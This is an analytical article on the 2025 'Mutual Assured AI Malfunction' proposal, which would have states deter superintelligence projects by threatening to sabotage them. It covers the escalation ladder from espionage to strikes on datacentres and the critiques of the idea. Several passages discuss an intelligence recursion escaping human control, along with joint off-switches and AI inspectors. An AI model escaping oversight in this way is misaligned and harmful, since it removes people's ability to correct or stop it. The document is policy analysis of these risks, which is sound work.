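# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: Deterring Superintelligence Projects by Threat of Sabotage

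## Deterrence and why superintelligence is treated as a security threat

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation may be enough to stop it from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, modeling it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

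When the paper came out in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a contractor that supplies training data and testing to AI developers and the US government. The Center and Scale had already built a test of AI honesty together, which the Center presented in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the same issue that announced the paper.

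Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were an unusual group to make this argument. Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, and people in that position more often ask for a pause in development, but he proposed that states prepare to attack each other's AI projects. Schmidt and Wang came from the industry that stood to gain from a government-funded race, yet they argued against one. Only two months earlier, Schmidt had called for American investment in open-source AI to counter the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

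The timing also mattered because in November 2024 a US congressional commission had proposed a state-backed push for superhuman AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Nolan also quoted the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had just declared the country "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Hendrycks explained the decision to publish in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast interview. He said AI systems were improving quickly at reasoning and China had narrowed the gap, so a plan that depended on a large American lead no longer looked safe. By 17 March, Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) had carried a rebuttal from experts at RAND, a US research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy.

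### What deterrence is

Deterring someone means getting them not to do something because they expect to be worse off if they do it. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, distinguishes this from compellence, which means forcing someone to do something. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a car owner who installs a camera and leaves nothing valuable on the seat. A thief could still break in, but expects less from this car than from the next one.

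Deterrence by denial makes an act look likely to fail or to yield too little, as an army stationed across an invasion route does. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act as feasible as before but threatens a penalty, such as prison for a thief, or economic sanctions or nuclear retaliation for an invader. Mazarr reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. Troops in the way are hard to misread, but an aggressor can convince itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment, because punishing is risky for the defender too. MAIM is mostly a threat of denial, since the sabotage is supposed to make the project fail. It also involves punishment when a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

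A deterrent threat has to make acting look worse than holding back, which is difficult when holding back already looks terrible. Japan's leaders knew the United States was the stronger country when they attacked it in 1941, but they thought holding back would be worse. Mazarr argues that aggressors act from a desperate sense of having to act about as often as from opportunism. This is a problem for any scheme to deter AI projects, because a government convinced that its rival is months away from a decisive AI system may regard restraint as its most dangerous option.

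Mazarr lists three conditions for deterrence to succeed: the other side must not be too strongly motivated, it must understand what the defender forbids and the consequences of doing it, and it must believe that the defender has both the means and the will to respond. Red lines, which are thresholds that trigger a response when crossed, relate to the second condition. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, writes that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, long-standing and protect vital interests. NATO and the Soviet bloc had decades to settle theirs in central Europe, but in 2025 nobody had a comparable history with AI projects.

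### Striking first, and why MAD took away the reason to

Strategists distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks, both of which a state makes for defensive reasons before its enemy attacks. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, defines a preemptive attack as one made in the belief that the adversary is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat, usually because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

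International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words, but their definition of MAIM centres on "preventive sabotage". "Preventive" is the right word under RAND's definitions, because a state that is training an AI system is not about to attack anyone.

In RAND's analysis, striking first is more attractive to a state the more certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and the greater the advantage of going first. Adverse political consequences can outweigh both factors. In October 1973, Israel decided against a preemptive strike on Egypt even though striking first offered a considerable military advantage.

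MAD addresses the second of these, the advantage of going first. McNamara (1967) gave the clearest public account of MAD in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, while he was US secretary of defense. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. In his terms, a state has a "first-strike capability" only if its attack would eliminate the other side's means of retaliation.

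The United States spread its forces so that no attack could destroy its ability to retaliate. McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers protected underground, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them under the sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers, about 40 percent of them always on high alert. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of those, used against the Soviet Union, would have killed over a third of its population and destroyed half of its industry.

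Even if a surprise Soviet attack had destroyed four-fifths of the alert American weapons, an extraordinary success, about 440 would have remained. That was enough to wreck the Soviet Union if they got through, so attacking first gained nothing. Once the Soviet Union had survivable forces of its own, the same was true for the United States. Because each side could count on retaliating after being attacked, neither had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons, which eased much of the pressure in a crisis.

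Deterrence depends on the retaliation getting through. A missile defence that could never stop 2,200 warheads might stop the few hundred that survive a first strike, so building defences makes striking first more useful. McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, and Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara also acknowledged, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that each side was inclined to see the other's weapons as preparation for a first strike. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences and so kept both countries exposed to retaliation.

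### Superintelligence and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks described a system far ahead of the world's best experts at virtually everything, including weapons research and AI research.

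Superintelligence becomes a security problem because it could be used for weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that it might bring. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that takes down a whole country's infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. The higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, is a lead so large that it overrides the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy.

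The paper's examples of how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence all threaten the surviving forces that MAD relies on. Better sensing and analysis might make the oceans "transparent" and reveal where missile submarines are hiding. AI might also locate every mobile launcher on land, or design a missile defence that finally works.

None of this has happened, and the evidence that any of it is achievable is thin. The same paper cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as a costly failure to overcome the advantage of offence. Its argument therefore depends on superintelligence succeeding where a great deal of money and human talent failed. Hendrycks answered, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, that anyone who doubts this is betting that technology has little room left to advance and that no amount of extra intelligence would produce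 a destabilising breakthrough. That seems fair, but it shows only that the possibility is hard to rule out, not that it is likely. Governments still plan for threats they cannot rule out, and McNamara said that security meant assuming a "worst plausible case".

The incentive for sabotage comes from capabilities that would shift the balance of power between the great powers. AI with expert-level skill in virology would also worry every government, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues, but mainly because of what terrorists and other rogue actors could do with it. He expected great powers to cooperate to keep it from such actors, much as they agreed to ban biological weapons.

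### Intelligence recursion

The route to superintelligence that most concerns Hendrycks and colleagues is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research and worry that it could let a state advance quickly enough to surprise its rivals. The underlying idea is old. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon outstrip us, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described machines redesigning themselves in an accelerating "intelligence explosion".

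In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Software is easy to copy, so the developer runs 10,000 copies at once. Together, the copies could in theory do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. For comparison, Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200 in the interview with Frazier and colleagues.

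A million researchers would not produce a millionfold speed-up, because they would have to share a limited stock of chips and some experiments can't be sped up. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also consider a more cautious case, in which the recursion speeds up progress only tenfold. Even that would fit a decade of AI development into a single year. A rival that started twelve months behind would be about ten years behind, measured at the old pace, before it understood what was happening. This is why they think a recursion could yield a lasting lead even if it never became explosive.

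Hendrycks and colleagues also think a recursion would probably go wrong. Existing safeguards are unreliable even for current AI, and no one can test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without running the risk that the test is meant to study. They write that if people start one at full throttle, losing control is "highly likely and the default", a judgement they don't support with a calculation. Other researchers share the worry in a weaker form. According to the paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, the three most-cited AI researchers, regard an intelligence explosion as a credible risk that could end in human extinction.

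A government might start such a project because the potential gains are so large, and because losing to an enemy can seem worse than risking everyone's lives. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists briefly feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

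### A threat to rivals either way

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the dilemma of a government watching a rival try to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the AI, the rival may gain a strategic monopoly, and the watching state would survive only as long as the rival allowed it. If the rival loses control, the AI may endanger everyone, including the watching state. The government does not need to know how good the rival's safety engineering is to see the project as a threat, because better engineering only shifts the danger from loss of control to the rival's monopoly.

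A state also doesn't need to know a rival's intentions to feel threatened. Hendrycks and colleagues share a common view in international relations that states, with no world government above them, must protect themselves and cannot rely on others' goodwill. The first half of the dilemma is weaker for anyone who thinks a treaty or a long friendship could make a rival's promises believable. British leaders, for example, do not worry about American submarines. Hendrycks himself told Frazier and colleagues that states might later accept superintelligence under "more agreeable conditions", with clear sharing of the benefits or a multilateral project.

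An American superintelligence project could also fall short and produce a strong AI system that changes little. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a possible outcome in which the United States pulls ahead of China and keeps control, but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. They expect Beijing to treat even this attempt as a severe escalation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a project will succeed, and a government that waits to find out may lose the chance to respond.

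## What the 2025 proposal says

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject three existing answers to what a government should do when it feels threatened by a rival's superintelligence project: leave AI development alone, agree to stop it, or win the race. They propose a "Multipolar Strategy", which assumes that several powers will continue to have advanced AI and tries to stop any one of them from using it to dominate the others.

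### The strategies it rejects

The hands-off strategy treats AI as ordinary software. Its supporters want no government limits on developers, on the sale of AI chips, or on the release of model weights, the files that contain what an AI system has learned, which anyone with enough hardware can run. They argue that rules would slow American companies and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think this is a serious position on national security, because this openness would give terrorists and hostile states expert help with bioweapons and hacking. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks also disputed the claim about defenders. He said attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so giving everyone the same tools would not remove that advantage.

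Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would all stop developing AI, either immediately or once tests showed that a system had a hazardous capability such as advanced hacking. But militaries want these capabilities, so a defence ministry would see a test result meant to trigger a pause as a sign that its programme was starting to succeed. A treaty wouldn't fix this without a way to check compliance, because each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue itself.

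The objection is mostly to relying on a voluntary halt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. Hendrycks was no more hopeful that companies would pause on their own. He told Frazier and colleagues that competitive pressure largely determines what AI companies do, and that lobbying them to do more on safety might get another 1 percent of their budgets spent on it at best.

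The monopoly strategy is the "Manhattan Project" that the US congressional commission had recommended. The government would gather chips and top researchers into one project, build superintelligence first, and then dictate terms to everyone else. A gentler version is an international consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers had shown less interest in it.

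The original Manhattan Project was secret, but Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could keep such a project secret today. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. Hendrycks (2025) adds a staffing problem in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong. Many researchers at American AI companies have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. A project that excluded them would lose much of the talent it needed to stay ahead.

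The main objection to a Manhattan Project is that it works only if China and Russia do nothing while the United States approaches permanent superiority, or a loss of control that could kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think those states would attack the project instead, and they base the rest of their argument on that prediction.

### Why MAIM is supposed to be the default

The prediction starts from states' motives. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a TIME article by the same authors published the week of the paper's release, presents the argument to a general audience by reversing the usual roles for American readers. In its scenario, Beijing has pulled ahead of the American AI companies and is close to building a superintelligence that could improve itself. US national security would be in deep danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, and Washington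 might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres to prevent it. By the same reasoning, Xi Jinping should be expected to respond this way to an American project. So should Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first and therefore has more to gain from stopping other people's projects than from running his own.

States also have the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Large projects depend on expensive hardware concentrated in a few conspicuous places, and on companies whose security is weak against foreign intelligence services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states wouldn't need new organisations to exploit this, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. The argument therefore doesn't depend on national leaders having thought hard about superintelligence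 beforehand.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could do little to protect its project from sabotage. An above-ground datacentre has no good defence against modern missiles. Burying it would add years of construction and enormous expense, and wouldn't stop hackers or a disloyal employee. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the government cares about until it gave up the project. Protection takes money and time away from AI development, so a state that invests in it may fall behind its rivals.

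A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect a rival to disable the project before it is finished, so the bid looks likely to fail at great expense. If every major power reasons this way, none of them tries, and the resulting stalemate postpones superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because states don't need to negotiate a treaty to reach this stalemate, only to recognise the position they are in.

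Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate after an attack as under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also point out that MAIM doesn't rely on identifying the saboteur, because a government that expects its project to break down has a reason not to start it, whoever is responsible.

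Hendrycks and colleagues use "default" to make one claim about the present and one about the future. They think AI projects are already easy enough to sabotage for MAIM to describe the strategic situation. Governments had not necessarily noticed this. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already talking about such things. The essay in TIME similarly says that MAIM will become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility.

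Descriptions of what a threatened state would do also vary. The executive summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April 2025 version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that states may threaten to sabotage "destabilizing" projects for deterrence. This claim is narrower because it leaves out projects that merely compete. It also emphasizes the threat, which a state never has to carry out if deterrence works.

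### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They deny that they are advocating such attacks, but they do lay out the options in order of severity, with each one becoming more attractive when the milder ones aren't enough:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. This does no damage to the project, but a state needs the information to decide whether the project is dangerous and what it would have to disrupt. States spy on each other all the time, so this is also the rung least likely to provoke a crisis.
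2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders interfere with a project so that it fails or produces a disappointing AI system. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, is the paper's precedent. The victim may put the trouble down to ordinary technical faults, which gives neither government a public insult to answer.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** A state openly disrupts a datacentre or the infrastructure that it depends on. The damage can be more direct because the attacker no longer has to hide it. The victim now knows that it has been attacked, and so may everyone else.
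4. **Kinetic attack.** A state physically destroys datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders would consider this if everything else had failed, on the grounds that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse. They think it is probably unnecessary, though, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless".
5. **Broader hostilities.** The conflict spreads beyond AI. A state threatens other things that its rival values, or moves up the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve this for dire circumstances.

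States can also use the lower rungs to send messages. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state that keeps pursuing superintelligence after its rivals have objected. The rivals respond with gradually stronger interventions, which show that they are serious and that worse could follow. If the two sides had never agreed on what was unacceptable, the state would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

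More dangerous work should also get a stronger response. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a ladder of responses with thresholds, and the activity they most want to deter is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is doing this. Threatening that activity in particular could also push a determined rival towards slower and less risky research methods, even if it refused to give up on superintelligence.

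### How states would keep the standoff stable

States maintained nuclear deterrence through measures such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to maintain MAIM just as deliberately. Otherwise, limited sabotage could escalate into war. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government could therefore start with measures it can take alone.

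A state could start by making its escalation ladder clear. If a Chinese cyberattack halted an American AI project, Washington might take it for a limited move against one datacentre or for the start of a general attack on the United States, and would respond very differently in each case. If both governments had explained their ladders beforehand, Washington could more easily believe that the attack was limited. A secret willingness to sabotage doesn't deter anyone, so Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, which means that each side knows about the other's readiness and knows that the other knows about its own.

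A clear escalation ladder would not deter a terrorist group or reckless regime that didn't care how others responded, and such a group or regime might start a dangerous project if it had a large stock of AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count measures against chip smuggling as part of maintaining MAIM. MAD similarly relied on nuclear weapons staying in the hands of governments that wanted to survive.

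Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that missiles are unnecessary. A government whose only effective weapon is an air strike has to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting its project continue. With good cyber options, it could stop the project at much lower risk, and the threat would be more credible because leaders would be more willing to carry it out. In TIME, they call on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival AI programmes. Surveillance matters because a state that can't see what its rival is doing may attack too early, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect to happen if visibility stays poor.

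Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build large datacentres in remote areas, so that an attack would hurt fewer people. This applies the Cold War idea of "city avoidance", which meant aiming nuclear weapons at military bases and away from cities. Hendrycks wanted to keep mutual assured AI malfunction from becoming "mutually assured human destruction". The recommendation is meant for attacks on power supplies as well as missile strikes. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that cutting off a datacentre's power would be much more provocative if the same power plant also supplied a city.

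Hendrycks and colleagues also ask states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that any sabotage can be confined to the former. Most AI computing has nothing to do with superintelligence, but a datacentre that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is running an intelligence recursion. A rival that couldn't tell them apart might attack both, taking down services that millions of people use and giving the victim a much stronger reason to retaliate.

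That distinction is hard to draw from outside, which is one reason for inspections. Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that a state able to sabotage a project could demand some transparency in return for leaving it alone. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Each side gave up some secrecy and in return had less reason to fear a surprise attack. Inspectors could prevent an attack on a suspicious datacentre by establishing that it was only running ordinary services.

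Governments and companies would worry that foreign inspectors might steal their code. The paper suggests having an AI system inspect the code and commands inside the facility and report only whether the project was complying. A human inspector would learn from the same material and might pass it on. Hendrycks presents this as something to work on as the technology becomes feasible, so states could not rely on it yet.

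Hendrycks and colleagues extend cooperation to joint off-switches, which would give states a shared means of shutting down AI projects. Under the basic form of MAIM, a state that judges a rival's project intolerable has to attack it. If the rival had already accepted an off-switch, the states could stop the project under their agreement, without an attack.

The proposal favours formal understandings between states not to fortify AI projects. This is its most counterintuitive measure, because a government would ordinarily want its most valuable datacentres to be as well protected as possible. But a state that starts putting one deep underground may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance that its rivals could not interrupt, and they may act while they still can. Missile defence caused a similar problem for MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rumours of fortification could raise fears.

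The same reasoning limits how secure AI companies should try to be. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks recommends SL3 or SL4 security, which can stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, over SL5, which is supposed to withstand a state. He told Frazier and colleagues that protection against a superpower would take many years and would make American companies less competitive, for example by forcing them to dismiss their Chinese researchers. It would also be destabilising, because China would lose sight of what the companies were doing. Under MAIM, it helps if each side's intelligence agencies can check on the other.

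### The rest of the strategy and the way out

Deterrence is one of three parts of the paper, and it is aimed at the great powers. Terrorists have no datacentres to threaten and may not care about retaliation, so the second part, nonproliferation, tries to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from them. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track uranium, AI companies would guard their model weights from theft, and safeguards in AI systems would block requests for help with things like bioweapons. Hendrycks argues in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that great powers share an interest in this, just as the United States wants Russia to know where its own fissile material is. The third part, competitiveness, covers how states can become stronger without making a bid for superintelligence. For the United States, this includes making AI chips at home, so that a Chinese invasion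 of Taiwan wouldn't cut off the supply, and bringing AI into the armed forces. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, it also includes laws for AI agents and measures to limit the political disruption from automation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged policymakers to put all of this into practice, and in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* it described the strategy as a way to ensure American leadership in AI.

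The three parts together are meant to leave plenty of room for AI development, though states would give up trying to get superintelligence first. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he expected AI companies to continue as fast as they could and states to keep competing over robotics, drones and chips. He compared this with the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but had stopped trying to regain a nuclear monopoly.

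Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. They think the threat of sabotage would help bring this about, because governments don't usually let foreign inspectors into sensitive facilities without a strong reason, and the prospect of an attack on those facilities would be one. Once inspections worked, states could use them to enforce limits on AI that they couldn't have trusted each other to keep before. A moratorium could then become realistic, because states could verify and enforce it.

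Hendrycks and colleagues hope that relations between the great powers would improve in the meantime. If AI made every major economy richer, leaders would have more to lose from conflict and more to gain from trade, and the rivalry might ease into something like the détente of the 1970s. States could then attempt an intelligence recursion together, slowly and with a low tolerance for risk. Several governments would supervise it, with a negotiated agreement on how to share the benefits.

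These conditions address both reasons superintelligence threatens rival states. An agreement to share the benefits, with other governments watching, would make it much harder for one state to turn the result into a strategic monopoly. The slow pace is meant to reduce the danger of losing control by giving people time to prepare and to oversee each stage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want anyone to attempt a recursion under the pressure of a race.

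## Whether it legitimises attack or describes existing incentives

Training an AI system in a large datacentre is ordinary business today, while firing missiles at the building would be unacceptable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who both work on AI policy, point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM can hold only if governments come to almost the opposite view and treat a big training run or a huge new datacentre as an act of war. They raise this as a reason to doubt that MAIM will come about, but it also supports a more serious charge, that people who present sabotage as a normal instrument of policy help to make it normal.

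Most datacentres are civilian property. People work in them, and hospitals, banks and shops run on the computing they supply. A government that bombed or hacked one today would struggle to justify the attack to its allies and its own public. It could claim to be upholding deterrence, though, if strategists had spent ten years treating such attacks as part of a recognised system, with a name, an escalation ladder and a comparison to the policy that kept the nuclear peace. It could make that claim even if the project it attacked was nowhere near superintelligence, because under the basic form of MAIM each state judges for itself which of its rivals' projects are bids for dominance.

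In March 2025, the RAND experts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded to the paper by calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", a phrase Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. Mazarr took the objection further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which made a first strike useless. In his view, MAIM institutionalises first strikes by keeping each side permanently ready to attack a rival that has attacked nobody.

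### How MAIM's authors answer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated the accusation that they legitimise attack. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. If so, they are reporting on a situation that exists whether or not anyone likes it. In the sixth of the paper's questions and answers, they deny wanting countries to attack each other's AI facilities. They say they are analysing how deterrence might work for AI, and that analysing mutual assured destruction was never the same as advocating nuclear war.

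The comparison with MAD is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the paper is calling for air strikes. But the comparison is limited, because analysts of MAD mostly studied retaliation, and the attacks in MAIM come first. Also, not everyone who explained MAD was a detached observer, since McNamara was setting out his own government's policy.

Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project could be justified, not only that states would be tempted to sabotage one. In their view, the RAND experts mistook self-defence for aggression. They argue that a bid for sole access to superintelligence is a bid for total dominance, and that no promise of good behaviour would make it safe for anyone else. The state that makes the bid is therefore the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its bid "can be considered an act of war". Rivals who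 threaten sabotage are trying to preserve some balance of power, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat can be a proportionate response.

If a project really would leave every other country at its owner's mercy, it is strange to call only the countries that object to it coercive, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the critics' description is incomplete. They add that even allies would have reason for alarm, since an AI that escaped its makers' control would threaten them too.

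But the argument may cover far more than Hendrycks and Khoja intend. To show that the danger is realistic, they say most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing ten years of research in one year or even a month. These are private companies' publicly stated business plans. If working towards a recursion is a bid for dominance, and such a bid is an act of war, then a rival government could describe much of the American AI industry as already committing an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that planning a recursion is different from starting one, or that a company's ambitions are not its government's. Those distinctions are sensible, but an attacker looking for a pretext would have no reason to observe them.

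Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because norms adapt to strategic realities, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They think governments will easily justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other countries once security officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Hendrycks had described how this might happen in his interview with Frazier and colleagues. He expected more and more decision-makers to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", which holds that enormously powerful AI could arrive within the decade.

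Norms can change that much, but those between the nuclear superpowers changed in the opposite direction. The superpowers came to tolerate each other's arsenals and to regard using them as unthinkable, whereas MAIM would need governments to tolerate attacks on AI projects and condemn building superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney mention a nuclear norm closer to this, which is that building the bomb is a red line for countries outside the small group of recognised nuclear powers. But that norm is backed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of the countries it binds agreed to sign, while the change Hendrycks and Khoja predict could begin with threats.

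A prediction that sabotage will become easy to justify also doesn't address the concerns of people who fear that it will. The prediction is in tension with the abstract, too. If governments have yet to accept that a superintelligence project warrants attack, MAIM "already describes" at most their vulnerabilities, not yet their policies.

### Description and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper never makes clear whether its claim is descriptive, that states will sabotage each other's projects and a stable standoff will result, or normative, that states should do this and the standoff is worth having. They assess only the descriptive claim. Delaney's separate article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also reads the paper descriptively, as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

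Other texts from the same camp are hard to read as forecasts. In TIME, Hendrycks and his co-authors told American readers that their country "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. Calling the response "retaliation" treats the project as the first attack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has also called on policymakers to act on the strategy.

A reader defending the paper in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's post conceded that the paper could have been clearer on this point, and separated its descriptive claim from its normative one. The descriptive claim is that other states can watch and cripple large AI projects, because these projects need a great deal of computing power in one place, and that states have a motive to do so if a rival is about to pull far ahead or lose control. The normative claim is that states should keep AI projects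 vulnerable even as technology and security improve. They might, for instance, agree to keep concentrating their computing power even when they no longer needed to.

This is the clearest statement of the position, and it also shows how much the normative claim adds to the descriptive one. The commenter suggests that a country could threaten to maim a project simply for trying to build a large datacentre underground. Datacentres are easy to attack today, but it doesn't follow that anyone should threaten a country for protecting its own. That conclusion needs a separate argument that shared vulnerability is safer than the alternatives.

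Governments could also reject MAIM altogether, and Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American strategy that does. The United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortify them, and hide its progress so that rivals didn't know where or when to strike. They admit that this would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders. The commenter agrees that a state could try to escape MAIM in these ways and calls the threat of all-out retaliation plausible, though destabilising. MAIM is therefore one policy among several, and its proponents still have to defend it against the others even if they call it the default.

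### Four claims in the descriptive defence

The descriptive defence combines four claims: states have a motive to sabotage rival superintelligence projects, they have the means to do it, they will do it, and saying so publicly does no harm. Each could be false even if the others are true.

A state's motive to sabotage a rival's AI project depends on whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) records that analysts still disagree about this. Wildeford and Delaney note that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and that it could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single moment would let one country impose its will. Hendrycks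 and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, but both sides accept that the size of the gap matters. The commenter who defended MAIM wrote that states would have less incentive to sabotage if they could be confident that the gap would stay small throughout. On that account, the incentive grows as governments come to believe in a sudden leap. Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials believe in one.

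Hendrycks and colleagues have better grounds for claiming that states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects, at least through espionage and hacking. Mazarr disputes the military part of this claim, arguing that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But sabotage may not require hitting that many targets, and most steps on the escalation ladder don't involve missiles.

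Strategic incentives make sabotage more likely but not certain, because even a government with both motive and means may hold back. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China could take down an American power grid without much difficulty, but doesn't because the United States would probably do the same in return. He offered this as evidence that deterrence is common between great powers. But fear of retaliation could also protect a datacentre, in which case it would deter the saboteur instead of the AI project.

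The claim that publicity is harmless gets no support from the other three, and it matters most to the charge of legitimising attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that stability requires states to "collectively recognize" the situation they are in, and that their readiness to maim should be common knowledge. MAIM works only if governments believe in it, so persuading officials in Washington and Beijing that each side will sabotage the other's projects begins to create the regime as well as describing it.

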